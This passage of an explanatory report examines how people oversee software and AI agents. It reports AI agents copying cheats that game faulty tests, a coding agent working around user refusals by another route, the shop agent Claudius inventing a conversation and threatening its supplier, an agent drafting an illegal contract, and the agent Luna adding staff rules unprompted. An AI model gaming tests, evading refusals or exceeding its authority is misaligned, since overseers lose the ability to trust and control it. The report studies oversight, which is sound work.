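Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against other agents copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it, even though nearly all of those cheats were labelled "rejected". Agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. Reversing an acceptance afterwards also helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had overturned the decision and penalised the cheater.

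Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterward. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

The habit could also carry over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, even with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting a new session may therefore remove much of the effect.

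All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the cheat in most experiments. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a firm should test the model it uses in its own setting.

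The purchasing agents at the retailer's 40 warehouses could spread a workaround in the same way. Suppose one of them splits a large order to stay below the approval limit, and the purchasing software marks each part as accepted. The other 39 agents can read the log and could conclude from the label that the method works, although no planner meant to approve it. The retailer can't count on noticing this, because frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute.

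Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The retailer, for example, could check running totals against a limit before marking any order as accepted. It could also keep rejected workarounds in a log that planners can read and agents can't. That would preserve the evidence for people without teaching the workarounds to other agents, though Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected workaround stops it from spreading.

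## Field studies of managers who override algorithms

Retailers let managers overrule forecasting and pricing software long before AI agents were available, and researchers have measured the results in working firms. The software in these studies calculates a quantity, price or staffing level from data. Unlike an agent built on a language model, it can't discuss decisions with planners, so the studies are better evidence about managers than about today's agents.

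### Why override records mislead

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, software sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after a range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a bigger discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overridden prices brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. The overridden prices earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the prices managers left alone.

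Managers choose which products to override, and they often choose ones that are selling worse than expected. Those products might have earned little at the software's price too, so their low earnings don't show that overrides lose money.

The same selection problem would affect the ice cream retailer. Suppose planners override 100 orders during a heatwave and lose $50 on each, while the orders they leave alone earn $30 each. If the software's versions of the overridden orders would have lost $200 each, the overrides saved $15,000, even though the planners look bad in the log. The bias can also make planners look better than they are. If they override only orders for products that sell steadily, those orders will do well almost whatever they change.

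Chen and colleagues describe research by Fogliato and colleagues on a child-protection hotline, where a technical fault sometimes gave the software incorrect data. Staff were more likely to override a risk score when it was wrong. Overridden cases can therefore differ from the rest before anyone intervenes.

*Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, examines how often managers follow the software's recommendations. That rate doesn't show whether their overrides help. As with the Spanish police officers who used Viogén, managers can have a high rate because the recommendations are good or because they accept them without checking.

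To measure the effect of overrides, a firm has to randomize which ones can take effect. It can exempt a random share of decisions from override, or it can let managers override only for randomly chosen products or stores. In the second case, it must compare all the products in one group with all those in the other, including the ones managers left alone, because looking only at overridden products brings back the selection problem.

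### Zalando's pricing experiments

Zalando blocked overrides at random in two experiments. The researchers ranked the proposed overrides by comparing the profit margin the software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at its own. To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment included only overrides in the lower half of this ranking. It covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and ran for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. The second covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides in the test group regardless of rank.

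Both experiments assigned similar products to the same group, because a discount on one dress can take sales from another. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers wanted to discount.

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower half | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: lower half | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
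| Second experiment: upper half | −51% | −32% |

The finance director's ban would also have blocked the good overrides, so it would have cost Zalando revenue without a clear gain in profit.

The two results for the lower half are far apart. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second experiment had too little data to detect the gain, but even the top of its plausible range is only about 30%. Part of the gap may arise because some of the overridden products in the first experiment were losing money on average, which made total profit small and turned a modest gain in euros into a large percentage. Two weeks is too short to show whether Zalando later had to discount the unsold clothes more heavily. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

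The managers knew about new fashion trends before they appeared in the sales data. The software accounted better for differences between countries, while managers set the same discount everywhere. The software also had limits that managers could exceed, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Huelden and colleagues think the best overrides were those that exceeded such a limit when the software's forecast supported doing so. In these cases, the manager may have helped as much by allowing the change as by knowing something the software did not.

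One proposal uses the ranking to block poor overrides and let good ones through. This screen relies on the forecast that the manager may be trying to correct, so it could block an override from a manager who has spotted a trend the software has missed. It also doesn't teach the software anything about the trend. The ice cream retailer could use a similar ranking more cautiously by sending doubtful overrides to a second planner.

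### Vetoing a decision and correcting a forecast

An older experiment found that buyers' vetoes of software recommendations helped with new products but hurt with established ones. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied an American chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software used car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. Buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

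For each product, the chain followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the buyers in the rest. After 12 months, profit was 5.77% lower where the buyers had the final say. That average is somewhat uncertain, because it was only narrowly distinguishable from chance in most of the researchers' checks. The result was much clearer for new products, where the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23%. The overall effect was negative because most of the parts were for established or declining products.

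The buyers' advantage was information from their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore see which parts are failing before an independent retailer does. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers discussed these failures all the time. The software had no access to those conversations, and a buyer's veto kept a product on the shelf without giving the software the reason.

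A later experiment let managers put such knowledge into the calculation. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele studied 17,476 products at a spare parts chain. For some products, 24 merchants could change the demand forecast before the inventory software used it, while for the others the software used the forecast unchanged. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average, according to the paper's abstract.

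The difference in results could come from the kind of decision as well as from where people stepped in. The earlier experiment covered only products that the software had already flagged as poor, and buyers could only keep or remove them. It is still plausible that managers should correct forecasts and leave the final decision to the software, because the software can work out the best stock for each store from the better forecast.

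A manager's change to a forecast adds errors as well as removing them. Kesavan and colleagues call the software's error ε and the manager's change η. Leaving aside any constant bias, the change makes the forecast more accurate only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

To improve the forecast, a merchant's changes must remove more error than they add. Suppose the software's forecast is always off by 20 units, too high as often as too low, and a merchant always moves it by 10 units. A move in the right direction reduces the error to 10, and a move in the wrong direction increases it to 30. The squared error is 400 without the merchant, 100 after a good move and 900 after a bad one, so the merchant has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to lower the average. A merchant who is right 60% of the time does better than chance at picking the direction but still makes the forecast worse on average.

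The chain's merchants passed this test. Their changes added about 2,360 to the variance of the forecast errors and removed about 4,130. The average squared error fell by about 61% for new products but barely changed for established ones.

When Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the gross margin they had earned in the previous year, the top fifth accounted for about 97% of the extra profit. Among products between 60% and 80% of the way down the list, the merchants' changes to the forecasts reduced profit. Yet they made changes for about four in five established products, whether margins were high or low. The ice cream retailer could copy the useful changes by asking its planners to review forecasts only for its most valuable and newest products.

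### Teaching the software what managers know

Managers' changes can also train the software. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) studied 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets. Store managers regularly changed the software's suggested orders. According to the working-paper version, they moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. This makes sense if they were considering when staff would have time to handle the deliveries.

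The researchers then developed a method that learned from these changes and adjusted the software's suggestions. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. The managers' changes had revealed a cost that the original software managed badly, and once the new method included that cost, the software could manage it better than they did.

Training software to copy managers' changes is risky when those changes come from habit rather than knowledge. In the field experiment in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers delayed orders the software recommended and hurried to place orders when it recommended none. The paper suggests that behavioural biases may be the cause. Software trained on those orders would copy any such biases.

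Imitation can still help by making people more consistent. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium seller and showed salespeople their own model's price for new quotes. Profit on those quotes was 11% higher than on quotes without the model's price. The models lacked the salespeople's private information about customers, but they applied each person's usual policy consistently. A separate calculation suggested that the salespeople would do better than their models on unusual or complex quotes. This is a reason to escalate cases to people by type, as the retailer might with new products.

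Another approach combines a person's judgement with the model's predictions during training. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested one such method in a laboratory experiment and a field study. The method was more accurate than four established ways of combining people and software, including letting people adjust the finished forecast, but it performed about as well as a fifth. The study is therefore stronger evidence for using human judgement in training than for this particular method.

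Chen and colleagues briefly describe two other field studies. Liu and colleagues found that a replenishment algorithm ran out of stock less often than human buyers and held less inventory. The comparison does not show whether a buyer who could correct the algorithm would have done better still. Sun and colleagues studied warehouse packing, and Chen and colleagues cite that study as evidence that workers' knowledge can improve software.

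Overrides can affect what pricing software learns even when nobody plans to train it on them. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a theoretical paper, points out that overrides change the demand data the software uses to update its recommendations. Suppose a manager cuts the price of ice cream because the weekend will be hot. If the software's data include the lower price and the higher sales but not the weather forecast, it may credit the discount with sales that came from the heat. It will then recommend discounts too readily in cold weeks. This problem adds to that of censored feedback, because it can arise even when no shelf is empty.

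### Amazon's "hands off the wheel"

Amazon went further than the firms in these studies and tried to reduce overrides across its retail business. Its vendor managers used to forecast demand, negotiate with brands and place orders. In 2012, senior leaders began asking whether software could do this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz.

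Standard forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million. So the team tested new formulas on the previous year's orders and compared the results with what human staff had done. When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them to vendor managers as advice. In 2015, the project became "hands off the wheel", and managers had to let the software act.

At first, Amazon's managers could easily override the software. If a brand told Amazon about an upcoming advertising campaign, for instance, a manager could increase the order to meet demand that the software had not predicted. Later, anyone who overrode the software had to justify the decision, and the push to automate made managers reluctant to override it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). TheWrap adds that some overrides needed approval from a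 category manager, and that senior leaders set high targets for the share of actions taken without human involvement.

Such a target measures how rarely people intervene, regardless of whether they should. A manager who knows about an advertising campaign may choose not to override the software to avoid missing the target. Requiring managers to give a reason for each override is more useful, provided someone uses the reasons to improve the software. The published accounts do not describe a randomised test of the overrides that Amazon discouraged. They rely largely on former employees, one of whom told the Los Angeles Times that the software was "a better model" than manual ordering.

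At Amazon, managers' work moved from changing orders to finding faults in the data. The company's forecasts once failed for products as simple as white socks. Ralf Herbrich, who led the machine-learning team, ordered a review and found 58,000 colour categories, many of them created by misspellings or unusual spellings. The forecasts recovered once Amazon standardised the colours, according to TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*. Standardising the colours fixed the forecasts for many products, which overriding individual sock orders would not have done.

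Amazon's company blog, summarising an article by Kantrowitz, said the aim was to automate tasks so that people could build new products, not to eliminate jobs (Amazon, 2020). But one former employee told Kantrowitz that some product categories had gone from 12 people to three in two years, with many of the vendor managers moving to other roles. A smaller team has less time to talk to suppliers, and the car parts buyers got their most valuable information from such conversations.

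Overrides can be hard to measure, as a 2026 dispute over staffing at Amazon warehouses shows. Amazon was testing software that checks staffing every few minutes and recommends moving workers between areas. *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), from the newsletter Shopifreaks, relays Business Insider's reporting that managers overrode the software, switched it off or found ways around it. Some managers said it treated a brief lull in packages as a reason to cut staff. Others complained that it ignored differences between workers, as BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also reports.

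Some managers had less defensible reasons. Amazon's internal documents described overstaffing and time-record edits that hid extra hours, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting. Hidden overrides damage the data more than open ones, because the records no longer show how many people did the work.

According to one internal document, Amazon could not really measure the software's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. Another called "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026. Amazon disputed the story, saying that it was testing the software at a small number of US sites, that managers still made final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document.

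The document was right that Amazon cannot observe the results of a recommendation nobody follows. But enforcing every recommendation would hide what managers could have improved. Amazon could enforce recommendations during randomly chosen shifts and allow overrides during the others, then compare output, delays and labour costs across all shifts in each group. Managers would also keep some discretion, which may make them more willing to accept the algorithm, since participants in the laboratory experiment by Normann and colleagues used an algorithm more when they could override it. The comparison works only if managers record staffing honestly, and they have less reason to do so if Amazon treats every override as disobedience.

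## Usage records and surveys of supervision in practice

The largest records of how people supervise agents built on language models come from programming, because a company that sells a coding agent can see when users approve, refuse or interrupt its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from other firms' agents that run on Anthropic's models.

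### More automatic approval and more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

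Both rates can rise together because they measure different intervention points. When an agent has to wait for approval, a user can refuse an action without interrupting the agent. Without that approval step, the user has to interrupt the agent to stop the action. A planner who switched from approving each ice cream order to watching a dashboard would produce the same two changes. Anthropic interprets the pattern this way and adds that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in.

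This change of method probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose users interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each action and at another when they don't, and experience changes only the share of sessions of each kind. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, the rate would have to be 1% when users approve each action and 21% when they don't, which is a surprisingly large gap.

Anthropic mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings steered newcomers towards approval. The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase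 less weight, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They interrupted about 9% of turns.

Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user gave the agent missing technical information or a correction that it could use. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many of the interruptions that gave the agent no such information ended the work.

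An independent record suggests that interruptions are a small part of supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. But after about 46% of prompts, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model did the labelling, so these figures are approximate.

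The two records differ on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

Frequent pushback did not guarantee safe code. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, users pushed back about as often as in other sessions, but an automated scan found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the laboratory finding that people often miss faults that don't visibly break anything.

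### Single requests and whole plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The company suggests that many users approve single requests by reflex and examine plans more closely.

The rates alone can't establish this. A rejection rate depends on how many proposals are bad, how many of the bad ones people notice, and how many good ones they refuse. If users refused only bad commands, a rate of 3% could mean that 3% of commands were bad and users caught them all, or that 22% were bad and users caught 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked.

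A plan also contains many decisions. Suppose users review each decision in a plan as carefully as they review a single request, and object to 3% of decisions. They would then accept a plan with 16 decisions only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time and reject it the other 39%, without reviewing any decision more carefully.

Someone may reject a plan because they want one step changed, or because they prefer another approach that is no better. Rejecting a plan causes little disruption because little of the work has been done, whereas refusing a command holds up work already under way. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty.

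Interviews lend some support to the idea that people pay more attention to plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Many worked hard on drafting plans with their agents but rarely watched the agents work. Several later treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done and checked it instead of the code. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

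More attention doesn't always lead to better decisions. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people made some correct plans worse by editing them. If the retailer tests its planners with invented orders, it could put some in weekly buying plans and some in single requests, then compare how often planners catch them.

### What the records leave out

None of these records shows whether an intervention or an approval was right. If a user interrupts an agent, nobody learns what the agent would have done next, which is another case of censored feedback. Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired more than half of their errors on desktop tasks without help, so some interruptions probably stopped agents that would have corrected their own mistakes.

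Most of the evidence also comes from one kind of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that other firms' agents took through Anthropic's public interface, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Programmers can test code before they release it, but a retailer can't test an order before placing it. Anthropic expects the shift from approving actions to monitoring them to be slower, or to happen differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

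Most of the data comes from one vendor's customers. Even in the independent collection by Baumann and colleagues, about 69% came from Claude Code. Programmers who publish their sessions may also supervise agents differently from those who don't.

For other firms' agents, Anthropic could see only individual actions. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them, and that 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. If that pattern is real, people supervise agents least on the tasks that take the most steps. But some firms may review the work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

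Comparisons of supervision methods have the same selection problem as override records. Anthropic examined sessions its safety system flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review of actions. Users were not randomly assigned to the two methods, so they may have used them for different work. A model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions that the safety system never flagged.

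Approval rates will soon be harder to interpret. On 14 August 2026, the automated check became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Many people who still approve each action will have chosen to, so they may be more careful than the users in the earlier records.

### What builders and managers report

Surveys cover fields other than programming, but they rely on what people say about their own systems. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 systems in production or pilot use, many of them in finance and corporate services. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

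These answers describe where designers have placed a person, but not how closely that person checks the agent's work. The fieldwork ended in November 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks, so the typical number of steps may have risen.

The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had their agents follow a preset workflow. Some teams limited the damage an agent could do by restricting its access. One agent, for example, could write fault reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Teams that used a second model to judge the agent's output sent doubtful cases to experts and checked a random share of the confident ones, much like the spot checks in Seck's design.

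Outside programming, teams often learned about mistakes slowly. In insurance, mistakes became apparent only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. A firm in that position can't use recent results to judge how well it is supervising its agents now.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks. Companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP helped fund the research. The sample leans towards systems that had succeeded enough to reach users. It is better evidence of how the teams behind those systems work than of how common each practice is.

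Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in business process management for *Agentic Business Process Management*. The specialists described a similar arrangement that they would like to have, in which agents handle low-risk work alone and people oversee critical decisions. They suggested starting with simple tasks and widening an agent's authority as trust grew. One said that an agent should never change source systems or install apps by itself, because other teams manage those areas.

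None of the 22 specialists had practical experience with such agents, and only ten knew the term "agentic AI", which the interviewers used to start the discussion. Two of the researchers worked at SAP, which sells business software. The interviews show what the specialists expect to want, which may change once an agent sends them 100 requests a day.

### Stated habits and recorded ones

In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use agents about permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents chose from lists of statements based on the interviews.

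| Statement about permission requests | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The 97% approval rate in Anthropic's records doesn't prove that survey respondents who say they read carefully are mistaken, because careful readers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The experiment with paid testers is a stronger reason to doubt them, although the respondents were volunteers from professional contacts and online communities and may care more about permissions than most people do.

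Settings are a better comparison, because they show what people allow before requests can tire them. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full control over the computer. Yet Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking.

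Many of those rules allow more than they appear to. A user who lets the agent run any Python program effectively lets it do almost anything the user's own account can do, including reading confidential files. The two samples contain different people, so it is unknown how many people broke their own rules. Still, a firm that wants to know what its agents may do should inspect the settings as well as ask the staff.

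### What agents could learn from approvals and refusals

Some researchers have proposed software that uses a person's past decisions to learn when to ask for permission. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline. If the retailer's planners approved 97 of 100 flagged orders without reading them, software that learned from their clicks could stop flagging such orders.

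Refusals can be just as unclear. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. A planner who rejects an order for 900 cases of ice cream could then specify that the refusal also covers splitting it into nine orders of 100.

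Even a clear correction made in a prompt doesn't carry over to the agent's next task unless someone also saves it. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed steered their agents mainly through prompts for the task at hand. But one developer described constantly improving a file of standing instructions for the agent, and called it "the most important asset".

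## Shops and a café run by AI agents

Usage records mostly cover single sessions, but a shop stays open for months, so its owners can see whether an agent still follows a correction a week later. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems, has helped put agents in charge of three small businesses: a shop in Anthropic's offices, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. None had a similar human-managed business as a comparison.

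### Project Vend: a correction that lasted a few days

In the first phase of Project Vend, in early 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius sold snacks to Anthropic's staff from a small fridge and some baskets. Claudius, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler. Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into discounts and free items.

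One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. A shop that gives nearly everyone 25% off has to set its prices a third above cost to break even. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but nothing in the shop's software enforced the new policy, and Claudius was offering codes again within days. Anthropic concluded that the agent "did not reliably learn from these mistakes", although Claudius had tools for keeping notes.

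The notes could also be wrong. At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after its notes recorded an equally fictional meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. A firm that lets an agent keep its own notes should read them now and then, because the agent may later treat a false entry as real experience.

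### New tools and a human check on purchases

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company made many changes in a few months, including moving Claudius to newer models, rewriting its instructions, and adding a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with losses largely disappeared.

Several new tools dealt with particular mistakes from the first phase:

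- The stock list always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, so it was less likely to sell at a loss.
- A web browser let it check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites.
- Payment links let it collect the money before ordering, which protected it from customers who asked for something expensive and then didn't pay.
- A customer database kept track of orders, deliveries and suppliers.

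These changes had a lasting effect, unlike the conversation about discounts. Claudius no longer had to remember what a cube cost, because it was shown the cost whenever it set a price.

The company also kept a requirement that a person approve each purchase, and enforced it by giving Claudius no access to a payment system. Customers had talked Claudius into lowering its prices, but they could not talk it into buying something without approval because it had no way to pay. Anthropic does not report how often people refused a purchase or whether Claudius learned anything from the refusals, so it is unclear how much the approval requirement contributed to the better results.

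### The AI chief executive

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report its progress. Cash required Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and to set prices that left a margin of at least 50%.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Yet Cash denied more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, which implies roughly 800 or more approvals. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The shop loses the whole price on a refund or store credit, but usually only part of it on a discount.

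A firm that measured only discounts would therefore have considered the manager, Cash, a success. For example, a shop that gives 100 discounts of $3 and ten refunds of $15 in a month gives up $450. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the total rises to $510, with $60 in discounts and $450 in refunds. Anthropic does not publish the actual amounts, but it says the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

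Cash may not have caused all of the fall in discounts. Anthropic had also improved Claudius's instructions, and its staff were getting tired of asking for deals. Customers who still tried got better deals. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock.

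The AI manager also needed supervision. Staff sometimes found in the morning that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence", and eventually stopped this by rewriting Cash's instructions. During a vote on what to name the new chief executive, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius then announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to give the job back to Cash.

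### Why procedures helped more than the manager

In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waiting times got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of its most effective changes, and compares such procedures to an institutional memory that stops employees from repeating common mistakes.

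The company thought the manager, Cash, helped less because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Both tended to please people. For example, if Claudius offers a customer a metal cube for $50 when the supplier charges $80, a manager that reads only the conversation sees a delighted customer and may approve the price for the same reason Claudius offered it. The required check compares the offer with the supplier's price, which neither agent had, even when both agents are confident.

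Project Vend is thus a practical example of the risk that an AI supervisor will share the blind spots of the agent it supervises. But the company never tested the procedure and the manager separately under otherwise equal conditions. It also introduced the procedure along with better research tools, without which the procedure would have been much less useful. The company's ranking of the procedure and the manager is therefore an informed judgement by people who watched the shop every day.

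A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful than the manager. Anthropic thinks it succeeded partly because it had a separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Adding an agent may help more if it takes over part of the work than if it checks another agent's decisions.

### A contract for onions

A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, $260 in total. The customer would buy the onions directly in January. If the price was then above $0.65, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was below, the customer would pay the shop. At $0.80, for example, the shop would owe the customer $60.

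Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. Cash cancelled the plan, apologised and said it would stick to legal ways of buying in bulk.

The human check on purchases might not have stopped this deal, because the shop could make the promise without buying anything, and any payment would have come months later. Claudius made a similar mistake when someone reported shoplifting and it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. A firm that controls an agent's payments should also control the commitments the agent can make in messages, for example by having a person approve any contract or job offer.

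In the onion case, the staff member corrected the agents and explained why, and they accepted the correction at once. But the company describes no new procedure for checking contracts after that. If another illegal offer had involved a different product, the shop would again have needed a customer or colleague who happened to know the law.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a boutique called Andon Market in April 2026. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, the company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna a $100,000 budget. Luna also had a corporate card and internet access, and its task was to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff after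 phone interviews. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

Accounting Today reported in April that the shop had lost about $13,000. SFGATE, as quoted by Slashdot, said that by mid-September Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the language model. According to The Next Web, Andon Labs never expected a profit.

The $40,000 fall in the balance probably understates what the shop cost. Over five months, rent comes to $37,500, and the two full-time workers the shop opened with would cost about another $35,000 if paid $20 an hour. The shop also had to buy its stock. Unless sales were much better than visitors describe, the balance seems to leave out some of these costs.

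Andon Labs could step in at any time and said it would do so if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. It also employed the workers itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and adding, "For now." These arrangements limited how much harm Luna could do to the staff.

The workers had much less authority, at least formally. When two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and the employee in the shop was not allowed to take their money. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks over failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken. Andon Labs had prepared for the possibility that Luna would make a terrible decision, but not that it would be unavailable. Andon Labs could have solved this by letting the employee take payments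 whenever Luna did not answer the phone.

The workers did overrule Luna. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that he sometimes ignored its requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. If he only ignored the request, Luna had no way to learn what the object was. A line in Luna's notes identifying the cover might have stopped the requests, if Luna read it before looking at the next photograph. The clerk also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off.

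Luna could also change staff rules. After it saw a worker using a phone during a quiet hour, it added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook, according to Claw Times, which cites NBC News. A co-founder of Andon Labs said this felt dystopian. A new rule affects every later shift, so a firm should require a person's approval for changes to staff rules, even if it lets the agent order candles without approval.

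### The August dismissal

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) called Luna's dismissal of a worker in August 2026 an apparent milestone in AI's move from workplace tool to workplace boss. The reported sequence gives the agent a smaller part:

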